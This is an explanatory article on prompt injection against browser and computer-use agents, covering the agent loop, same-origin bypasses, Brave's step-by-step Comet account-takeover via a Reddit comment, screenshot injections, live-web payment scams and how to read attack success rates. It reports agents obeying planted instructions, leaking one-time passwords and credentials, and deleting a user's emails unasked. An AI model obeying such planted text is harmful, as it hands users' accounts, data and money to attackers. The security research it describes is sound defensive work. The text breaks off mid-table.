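# Prompt injection against browser and computer-use agents

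## What a browser agent can read and do, and why that exposes its user

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and acts in a browser for its user. It clicks, types, fills in forms and moves between sites to complete tasks such as ordering groceries or answering a morning's email. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are agentic browsers, meaning browsers with an agent built in. Google added its Gemini model to Chrome, and Anthropic offers its Claude model as a Chrome extension. A computer-use agent operates the whole desktop, not just the browser, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

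Browser and computer-use agents have to read text that strangers wrote, and that text can include instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page, email, file or image, to make it act against its user's wishes. If the agent follows those instructions, the attacker has hijacked it.

### The agent's loop

An agent works in a cycle. One current design is open to view in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for software developers:

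1. The user's request goes to the model, together with a list of the actions it may take.
2. The model answers with one or more actions, for instance opening an address and then reading the page.
3. A program performs those actions in the browser and returns the results.
4. The results join the user's request in the model's context, the running text it works from, and the model picks its next actions.

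The cycle repeats, with no further word from the user, until the model replies in ordinary prose.

The model can read a page as an outline of its links, buttons and text boxes (the accessibility tree, which browsers also supply to screen readers), as visible text alone, or as a screenshot. Each element in the outline has a tag that the model can use to specify what to click. By default the model has 27 actions, which cover navigation, mouse, keyboard, forms and tabs. A developer can switch on four more, including uploading files and running JavaScript in the page. The model can send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and the Enter key, so it can submit a form before anyone looks at it. Anthropic tells developers to treat everything a page supplies as untrusted.

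### Why a page can give orders

An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles. A language model receives both as text, and it is useful because it follows instructions written in text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word-pieces that a model reads.

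Developers wrap each part of the context in markers that label it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool such as a browser, and they train the model to rank the user's words above a tool's output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether several models keep these sources apart. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity as it read identical text under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then gave the models text that sounded like one source but carried another's label, the models' internal activity matched the source the text sounded like. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded about 2 percent of the time where the model's confusion about the source was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. In a related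 attack, which forged the model's own reasoning, rewording the forgery to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

A model may refuse a planted command because it recognises that the text came from a page, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. The refusal looks the same in either case. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on this resemblance, which would explain why newly worded attacks so often succeed. In a test that let the attacker insert any text, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that six recent models could still mistake text in a tool result for the user's words. The models obeyed that text between 63 and 104 percent as often as they obeyed the same request from the user.

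Prompt injection is an attack on the user. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and types a message meant to make the model break its maker's rules and, in Willison's example, give out a recipe for napalm. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss the danger as embarrassing only for someone else. Prompt injection is more like phishing, a comparison Anthropic also makes. But a phishing email has to fool a person who can see it, while an injection has to fool only the agent. The attacker can hide the text from the user by setting it in white on a white page, so being good at spotting scam emails gives the user little protection.

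### Who can address the agent, and with whose logins

Suppose a user asks the agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains invisible instructions to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting any replies. Anthropic uses this example to explain why browsing makes prompt injection worse than it is for other agents. An attacker can plant instructions in any page, advertisement or embedded document, and an agent that obeys them can take many different actions.

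Sticking to reputable sites offers limited protection, because a reputable site may display content that anyone can post. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Instagram by sending a user a malicious direct message (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026). When the user asked the agent to summarize the page or the latest message, it collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them to the attacker. The firm lists X, Slack, LinkedIn, Reddit, GitHub and Wikipedia among the sites open to the same approach.

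The agent also acts as the user. A browser proves to a site that someone has signed in by sending a cookie, a small stored file, and Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers automatically reuse those cookies for the agent's requests. Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* advertises that Claude works "with your permissions, your logins, and your context". Zenity Labs objects in *Claude in Chrome* that the extension offers no way to turn the logins off. Information can also be exposed just by being on screen. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation.

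Willison's "lethal trifecta" turns these observations into a test. A setup is dangerous when it combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send data out.

With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction to fetch the data and pass it on. People tend to underestimate how easily data can leave. An agent can send out stolen text by putting it in a web address it opens, the address of an image it loads, or a link it offers the user to click. Trail of Bits attacked some browsers that restricted which sites their agents could contact and still got data out, in one case through ordinary Google searches.

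Willison's test covers theft, but an agent can do damage without stealing anything. Trail of Bits got an agent to silently sign its user into an attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. A planted instruction could also delete files or spend money. So even when a setup passes the test, what the agent can change still needs to be checked.

### The same-origin policy, and how an agent gets around it

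Since 1995, browsers have used the same-origin policy to stop code from one website from reading another website's data. Two pages have the same origin only if their scheme (http or https), host name and port number all match. Suppose a user has a mailbox open in one tab and a hostile page in another. If a script on the hostile page tries to read the mailbox, the browser blocks it because the origins differ. The user can still copy a line from an email and paste it into the other page, because the policy stops only automatic transfers that nobody authorised.

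An agent that reads both tabs runs automatically, like a script, but it reads and types the way the user does, so the browser's same-origin check doesn't apply. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how private text can leak as a result. The agent handles something private on one page, and the text stays in the agent's history. Later, it visits a page with a planted instruction. Following the instruction, it retrieves the private text from its history and writes it into a comment box or form.

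Wang and colleagues tested this with imitation websites and invented personal data. When the private page was a mailbox, Comet wrote the data into the hostile page in 31 of 45 runs and Atlas in 12 of 15. When it was an airline page, Comet did so in 34 of 45 runs and Atlas in 8 of 15. These figures are rough because each pairing of sites and model had only three runs, but the attack text was handwritten and not refined by trial and error. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, the leaks between separate pages disappeared once the researchers removed the planted text. But when one page displayed part of another site and the agent was asked to summarise the whole page into a text box, it copied the other site's data every time, with no attacker involved.

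In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers to see which leave this route open. They used small web pages about the animals that someone named Alice likes. The outer page mentioned cats, and a frame inside it, from a different site, mentioned horses. If an agent's answer included horses, it had read across origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran the tests in January and February 2026 and repeated each failed request at least three times, since agents do not behave the same way on every run.

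| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
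| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The four browsers at the top of the table could both read across sites and type, which together would let a hijacker steal data. Two of them, Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome, could read passwords that the screen showed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript inside pages, which the researchers considered the most dangerous capability. Copilot in Edge could read other tabs freely but could not act on a page, so a hijacker would have needed another way to send the data out.

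Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft on one product, Atlas in Agent Mode. Their hostile page contained a frame from another site and a simple planted instruction. When asked for a summary, the agent included the frame's text and entered it into a form, which submitted itself to the attacker's server. They also ran the attack in reverse, with a hostile frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying because sites that hold secrets usually block other pages from embedding them, while third-party advertisements are embedded in pages all over the web. They found no working injection on the other three exposed browsers, but they did not look hard for one. They claim only that if an injection succeeds on those browsers, the same-origin policy will not stop what follows.

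The safer browsers in this study were safer largely because they did less. Firefox AI Mode sent its model the page's main text when the user pressed a summarise button, left out any embedded frames, and gave the model no means of acting, so it could not do tasks such as booking a trip. It was the least risky of the seven browsers and also the most limited.

According to the University of Washington, Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings, Perplexity and OpenAI declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had not shown an end-to-end prompt injection. That is a fair description of a simplified demonstration, but the design problem remains, since the model's resistance was the only barrier between the two sites. Kohlbrenner concluded that "Browser agents aren't ready for the public." Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude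 for Chrome*, had gone further and doubted that anyone could build an agentic browser extension safely. Both judgements predate today's models, and the products have since changed, so a buyer would need to answer the table's questions again for the current version.

### When the agent has the whole computer

A computer-use agent runs the same loop but isn't limited to the browser. It sees the screen through screenshots, so an injection can be in a document or an image as easily as on a web page. Developers typically also give it a command line and a file editor, as in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*. The same-origin policy applies to websites inside a browser, so it doesn't restrict what the agent copies from one program to another.

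On a user's own machine, exposure depends on which programs the user approves. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* attaches warnings to some of them. Approving Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets the agent read or write any file, and approving a terminal amounts to giving it the command line. Claude can look at browsers and trading platforms in this mode but cannot operate them. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* recounts how the researcher Johann Rehberger used a single web page in 2024 to get Anthropic's computer-use demo to download and launch a program.

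### Mapping the exposure: "book me a flight"

A user who is signed in to email might ask a browser agent to book a flight. Mapping the user's exposure starts with identifying what the agent will read and who could have written it.

| What the agent reads | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| Search results and advertisements | Anyone who publishes a page or buys an ad |
| A fare-comparison site | The site, its advertisers, any traveller who leaves a review |
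| The airline's booking page | The airline, and whoever supplies the frames embedded in it |
| The mailbox, for travel dates or a confirmation code | Anyone who knows the address |

The agent can also open any web address, fill in any form, and press "Buy" or "Send". It can do this in every account where the browser is still signed in, including the user's mailbox and an airline account with passport details and perhaps a saved card. The mailbox matters most because other services send their password-reset links there, so someone who controls it can get into accounts the agent never opened.

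All three parts of Willison's trifecta are present, and closing the email tab removes none of them, because the browser is still signed in and a hijacked agent could open the mailbox again. Signing out would help, and so would using a browser that never had the login. Anthropic's Cowork product now includes such a browser. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*, it starts separately and the user brings in logins site by site, though Claude can keep using a login in later tasks. If that browser held only the airline login, an agent hijacked by a hostile traveller review could not reach the user's email, but it could still reach the passport number and buy the wrong ticket.

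## How a web page takes control of an agent: the Comet disclosures and later cases

In July 2025 Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, found that an attacker could use a single Reddit comment to take over the Perplexity account of someone who had only asked Comet to summarize the page. Chaikin and Sahib published the attack that August in *Agentic Browser Security*. The attack worked because Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request.

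### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

The attack had six steps. At each one, a protection that normally works on the web failed to help.

1. The attacker posts a Reddit comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. Sites strip program code out of comments so that one visitor can't run a script in another's browser. This comment contained only ordinary language, so there was no code to strip.
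2. The user opens the page and clicks Comet's button for a summary. People know to be careful about links and payments, but reading a page is usually safe, and the spoiler tag kept the instructions out of sight. Comet needed no further input from the user after this click.
3. Comet opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Reddit from doing this, but Comet opened the page just as the signed-in user would.
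4. Comet asks Perplexity to log in with that email address. Someone who is already signed in doesn't normally get a login form. The attacker's instructions used a slightly altered form of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treated as a different domain, so the existing login didn't carry over. Perplexity then emailed a one-time password.
5. Comet opens Gmail, where the user is signed in, and reads the password. A one-time password is supposed to prove that whoever is logging in controls the mailbox. Comet could read the mailbox, so it passed that check on the attacker's behalf.
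6. Comet replies to the original comment with the email address and the one-time password. Sites can reject a post that another site's script tries to submit in a user's name. Comet wrote its reply on Reddit itself, from the user's own session, so Reddit had no reason to reject it.

The attacker reads the reply and logs in. Steps 4 to 6 depend little on the account being Perplexity's, so other services that sign people in with an emailed code would be vulnerable to the same attack.

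A user watching the screen could have spotted the hijack, because summarizing a Reddit page doesn't require opening an account page, a login form or a mailbox. A user who looked away would later have found a login code they hadn't requested and a reply they hadn't written. By then the attacker might already have used the code.

### Perplexity's fixes and replies

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on 27 July and put in a first fix, which Brave retested the next day and found incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its last test before publication, on 13 August, suggested the flaw was gone, and Brave published its post on 20 August. Brave then tested again, found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and added a note to the post saying so.

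According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it. That is hard to reconcile with Brave's later note, unless "this vulnerability" meant only the demonstrated attack. A patch can block one version of an injection and leave others working, so a buyer who is told a flaw is fixed should ask which attacks the maker tried after the fix.

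Perplexity disputed the severity of another report, which the security firm LayerX sent in late August. It described a malicious link with instructions in the web address. Clicking the link once could send the user's emails and calendar data to the attacker. According to PPC Land, Perplexity answered that it saw "no security impact" and marked the report as not applicable. Its tone had changed by 22 October, when its security team called malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry".

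Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, Leo, when it examined Comet. Willison (2025) thought Brave was open to the same criticism it made of Comet. Brave's post recommended separating the user's instructions from the page's content, and he pointed out that nobody had yet shown a convincing way to do that inside a language model. Brave's commercial interest is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) provides some. It describes tests that Perplexity commissioned before Comet's launch, in which the testers used four injection techniques to extract private information from Gmail.

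### Instructions in a screenshot, and in plain view

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes two attacks that work even if any text a person couldn't see is deleted from the page before the model reads it.

The first was on Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person would be unlikely to notice. Text recognition picked up the words and passed them to the model along with the user's question, though Brave couldn't tell exactly how Comet read the image because it isn't open source. In the demonstration, the user asked who the author was. Comet followed the planted instructions, looking up the user's email address and sending it to another site as part of a web address.

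A filter for hidden text can't catch faint text in a screenshot because the filter works on the page's code. The code gives the colour, size and position of each piece of text, so the filter can find and delete a sentence that is white on white or beyond the edge of the screen. A screenshot contains only pixels, so there is no text to delete until text recognition extracts it. The model then receives plain words, without the faint colour that would have shown they were hidden. A developer could still scan those words for signs of an attack, but judging what text is for is much harder than checking whether it is visible.

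The second attack used visible instructions against Fellou, another agentic browser, which had some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted whatever was visible on a page. Fellou also sent a page's content to its model as soon as it arrived there, so the user only had to tell it to visit the attacker's page, not ask for a summary. As Willison describes the demonstration, Fellou then went to the user's Gmail to get the title of a recent email for the attacker. The user could have read the instructions too, but only once the page had loaded, when the model was already processing them.

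Brave had reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and the Comet flaw on 1 October. On 2 October, the day Perplexity made Comet free for everyone, Brave told the company that it intended to publish. Brave's timeline lists no fix for either flaw, and Willison couldn't tell from the post whether the makers had fixed them. Brave held back a third flaw, in Opera's Neon browser, at the maker's request and published it later.

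### Demonstrations in 2026

The Comet attacks relied on the model confusing a page's text with the user's request. In a test LayerX published in June 2026, the user had asked the agent to follow the page's directions. The page presented a puzzle as a game and rewarded deliberately wrong answers, so that the agent learned that normal rules didn't apply. The last step was to copy login credentials from a code repository. LayerX tried this on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. All six copied the credentials and gave them to the page.

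LayerX put the credentials in a harmless file for the test and reports one result per tool, without saying how many attempts it made. The test therefore shows that the attack can work on each product, but not how often. It also shows a limit of labelling text by its source, because a user who asks an agent to win a game wants it to follow the page's instructions up to a point. The agent still has to notice when a step goes beyond what the user intended.

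LayerX sent its findings to five of the makers in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026, so the results describe older versions than those on sale in June. It lists the responses as follows:

| Product | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI fixed the flaw |
| Comet | Perplexity closed or ignored the report |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Anthropic's patch failed |

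Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, repeated this list and asked the makers for comment, but printed no replies.

Other researchers reached agents through messages that arrive without the user visiting a hostile page. In March 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed that a malicious calendar invitation could hijack Comet and access local files and passwords in 1Password. According to the OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), an AI-written summary, Perplexity released patches, but default settings left some users exposed. At the Black Hat conference in August, Zenity extended this work to five products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was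 enough, without the victim clicking on anything.

Chaikin spoke at the same conference, a year after his first report. According to a summary by the security vendor Aviatrix, he said Comet, Atlas and Opera's AI browser were still vulnerable despite measures such as tagging untrusted content and asking for the user's approval.

### Injections on live websites

The cases so far all came from researchers testing products, but attackers have also planted instructions on public websites. In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler reported two such campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

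One attack used a site that posed as documentation for programming software. The attackers filled it with search keywords so that an agent looking for help with a coding problem would find it. Text positioned off the screen, and structured data meant for search engines, presented a $3 licence as the way to clear an error. The site took payment by card or in cryptocurrency and then generated a fake licence key. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that a Zscaler executive suspected the attackers kept the sums small to avoid triggering fraud alerts or exceeding agents' spending limits.

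Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and tested it on the site with 26 models, using no real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested, so those payments don't show that any agent had paid. The site also asked human visitors for the money, so even a matching payment could have come from a person.

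The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text was meant to make models recommend the fake site as the real one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site as real when Zscaler also gave them the genuine one. Without the genuine site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-written summary, overstates these findings by saying that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". Zscaler documented real attack pages and simulated payments, but no victims.

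Two large scans give an idea of how common planted instructions are. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and a colleague searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections, which they sorted by aim:

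| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI programs | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

(Some injections count under more than one aim.)

Most of these injections come from website owners who object to programs collecting their content. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted about 81 percent of the injections. Comments and other posts by users, the route in Brave's Reddit attack, accounted for under 2 percent. About 70 percent were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as page metadata and the technical headers that a server sends with a page, so many would never reach a browser agent. An agent working from screenshots wouldn't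 see those. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages containing injections, the models complied in at most 8 percent of trials, with the highest rate among smaller models reading plain text.

Google scanned the same archive and reported similar findings in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI programs away. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the files on a user's machine. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't give the underlying counts.

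Both scans probably undercount the attacks that matter most to people who use browser agents. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so it contains no mailboxes, calendar invitations or private messages. Searching for known phrases is also more likely to find crude injections. Instructions that present a payment as a routine step, as on the fake documentation site, may not contain any of those phrases.

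### Confirmed losses

At least one prompt injection has cost someone money, though not through a browser agent. In May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to translate it. The translation was an order to transfer cryptocurrency, and a second program, Bankrbot, treated Grok's reply as a valid command and carried it out. Giskard (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $174,000. About 80 percent of the money was recovered after holders of the currency identified the attacker.

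Nothing comparable has come out of the browser research. The Brave and LayerX attacks were demonstrations, and PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* found no confirmed exploitation of Zenity's August attacks and no verified loss to a customer. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for an ordinary break-in, because a hijacked agent uses the user's own login, and a bank or email provider can mistake its actions for the user's. Some victims may never learn that a web page was the cause.

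## How to read a published attack success rate

A developer can honestly quote very different attack success rates for the same model. In June 2026, Anthropic published rates of 0.19 percent and 31.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 in the same document. Neither test included the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. The lower rate came from a week-long prize contest in which every valid attempt counted, including failed ones. The higher rate came from a browser test built around strong attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses.

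To interpret a published attack success rate, a reader needs to know which attacks the tester used, how many tries the attacker had, which attempts were counted, and which safeguards were running.

### What goes into the fraction

The rate itself is a simple division:

*attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ attempts counted*

If a tester plants 100 injections and the agent encounters 50 and obeys 4, the attack success rate is 4 percent of all attempts, or 8 percent of the attempts the agent encountered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the test report released with the model, uses the second calculation for browser agents. Models take different routes through a site and some never reach the planted text, so dividing by all attempts would make a model that fails to reach it look safe.

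A third way is to count the scenarios that the attacker broke at least once. In the browser test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the attacker had 10 tries at each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.7 percent of the tries succeeded, but the attacker broke 11 scenarios, or 8.5 percent of them.

An attack success rate also depends on how the evaluators decide whether an attack succeeded. In November 2025, Anthropic had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge each run. It rarely missed a successful attack but sometimes counted attacks that had failed as successes. The browser tests in the 2026 system cards use a program that checks whether the attacker's goal was met.

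### Anthropic's figures, August 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic published its first attack success rates for browser use in August 2025, with the pilot of Claude for Chrome. Its testers ran 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In one successful attack, an email contained instructions to delete messages for the sake of "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation.

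The later figures in the table come from Anthropic's system cards, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and from two announcements about its Chrome extension, the more recent of which is *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Where a computer-use row has two figures, the first is the attack success rate per try and the second is the share of scenarios broken within 200 tries.

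| Published | Test | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Browser, 123 cases | Claude for Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Nov 2025 | Browser, 100 tries per environment | Opus 4.5, no extended thinking | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Nov 2025 | Computer use | Opus 4.5, no extended thinking | 0.71%; 28.6% | 0.32%; 14.3% |
| Nov 2025 | Computer use | Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |
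| Feb 2026 | Computer use, stronger attacker | Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 28.0%; 78.6% | 17.3%; 64.3% |
| Feb 2026 | Computer use, stronger attacker | Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 17.8%; 78.6% | 9.7%; 57.1% |
| Feb 2026 | Browser, 389 scenarios, 10 tries each | Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| June 2026 | Computer use, 14 scenarios | Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 7.14%; 50% | 5.11%; 57.1% |
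| June 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 tries each | Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 31.5% | 0.5%; updated safeguards 0.08% |
| June 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 tries each | Mythos 5, extended thinking | 29.7% | 6.5%; updated safeguards 0% |
| July 2026 | Computer use, 14 scenarios | Opus 5, extended thinking | 0.54%; 7.1% | 0.25%; 7.1% |
| July 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 tries each | Opus 5, extended thinking | 3.7% | 0% |
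| Aug 2026 | Browser, professional attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025 safeguards) |
| Aug 2026 | Browser, professional attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Aug 2026 | Browser, professional attacks | Fable 5 | – | 0.3% |

(Extended thinking is a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts.)

The table does not show a trend over time. Opus 4.6 scored 0.49 percent in the browser in February and Opus 4.8 scored 31.5 percent in June, but the attacks were mostly different. A figure for one kind of agent also does not apply to another. VentureBeat noted that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, with 200 tries and no safeguards, while the attacker in the computer-use test succeeded in most scenarios.

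### Why 1.4 percent became 16.7 percent

Opus 4.5 appears twice in the browser rows, both times with the November 2025 safeguards. The attack success rate was 1.4 percent in the first test and 16.7 percent in the second, which differed from the first in three ways.

The attacks Anthropic uses in its tests have become stronger. In November 2025 it used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. It said then that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. By August 2026 newer models were resisting every attack in that test, even without safeguards, so Anthropic replaced it with attacks from professional red-teamers.

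The grading also changed. A more capable system replaced the old judge, and people reviewed the successful attacks by hand. Fewer failed attacks are counted as successes this way, so these changes on their own should have lowered the rate.

Finally, the first test ran without extended thinking and the second with it. Thinking doesn't always lower the attack success rate. In June's browser test, Anthropic measured 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 with thinking and 17.8 percent without. A difference of that size could explain part of the twelvefold rise, but far from all of it.

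That leaves the attacks as the likely main cause, and they seem to have succeeded mostly by getting past the safeguards. Without safeguards, the model's attack success rate roughly doubled, from 8.0 to 17.6 percent. The safeguards prevented more than 80 percent of the successes in the old test, where the attacks were familiar, but only about 5 percent in the new one.

In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results for two versions of an automated attacker on the same 40 coding-agent scenarios. The second version was trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, the attack success rate was 2.68 percent with the first version and 90.93 percent with the second. Anthropic treats the second figure as a stress test because that attacker had practised on the test scenarios, which a real attacker can seldom do.

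### What repeated tries add

Opus 4.6 lost to 17.8 percent of single tries in the computer-use test. If every try were an independent draw with that chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be:

*1 − (1 − 0.178)^k*

If the tries were independent and each had the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 99 percent at the 24th try, and it would be practically impossible for all 200 to fail. Anthropic measured a 78.6 percent success rate after 200 tries, so the tries can't have been independent with equal chances.

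The later cards report 14 computer-use scenarios, and 78.6 percent is 11 of 14. Three scenarios apparently withstood all 200 tries, while an average of nearly 23 percent of tries succeeded in the other 11. The overall rate of 17.8 percent therefore describes neither group well. With safeguards, the overall rate fell by almost half, to 9.7 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 8 of the 14 scenarios.

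Which figure matters depends on the attacker. The rate per try applies to a criminal who gets one email in front of one agent, and the rate after many tries applies to someone who can keep rewriting the email. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have a harder task than its testers, because they don't know the exact set-up and repeated attempts risk detection. That argument is reasonable for an attack on one company's closely watched system, but less reassuring for a public web page, which many people's agents may visit. An attacker can also practise in private on an ordinary subscription.

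### What zero successes can prove

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes this as a possible turning point. It is a good result, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true attack success rate is zero.

If an attacker given ten tries per scenario breaks none of 129 scenarios, the result is compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a true break rate of up to about 2.3 percent for scenarios of this kind. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no breaks is (1 − *p*)^129, which is about 5 percent at *p* = 2.3 percent. When no scenario is broken, dividing three by the number tested gives approximately this upper limit.

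Ten tries at one scenario are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because attacks always fail in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. Dividing the number of successes by all 1,290 tries, which gives 0.23 percent, wrongly treats every try as independent.

Even the 2.3 percent holds only for attacks like those in the test. In November 2025, no attack on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded in the computer-use test, which allowed 200 tries per scenario. Three months later Anthropic used a stronger attacker, and 28.0 percent of single tries succeeded against the same model, a rate no one could have calculated from the first test.

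### Which safeguards were running

The "model alone" figures don't describe a product that most people can use. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, for instance, always runs with probes, which scan incoming content for injections. The 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 also required auto mode, which adds an action classifier to check what the agent is about to do. A buyer should check whether the product has the same protections turned on.

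The lowest reported attack success rate sometimes describes safeguards that customers don't have yet. When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, the safeguards in use let through 6.5 percent of browser attacks. Anthropic developed updated safeguards that lowered the rate to zero, and said it planned to deploy them.

The figures without safeguards are still useful because they show how much protection depends on the added layers. Without safeguards, 29.7 percent of browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 5.9 percent against its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so newer models are not always harder to hijack. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also found Opus 4.8 less robust than Opus 4.7 as an agent, and expressed doubt that safeguards added at deployment close such a gap. Browser results since then suggest that they do for the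 attacks Anthropic tested, but the November 2025 safeguards also looked good until the attacks changed.

Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects hacking requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the first of the two coding tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The combined attack success rate was 9.26 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for Opus 5. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse by users had sent most of the requests to a model more vulnerable to attacks by third parties. Probes reduced the combined rate to 2.05 percent.

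### Tests from outside the maker

The best comparison between AI developers is the security firm Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. It grew out of a public contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (2026). The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes helped build the benchmark, but so did several AI developers, including Anthropic, so it is only partly independent.

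The version that Anthropic reported in July 2026 has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. Contestants had tried to make agents leak data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money. The benchmark reuses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The main figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries:

| Model | Success within 15 tries |
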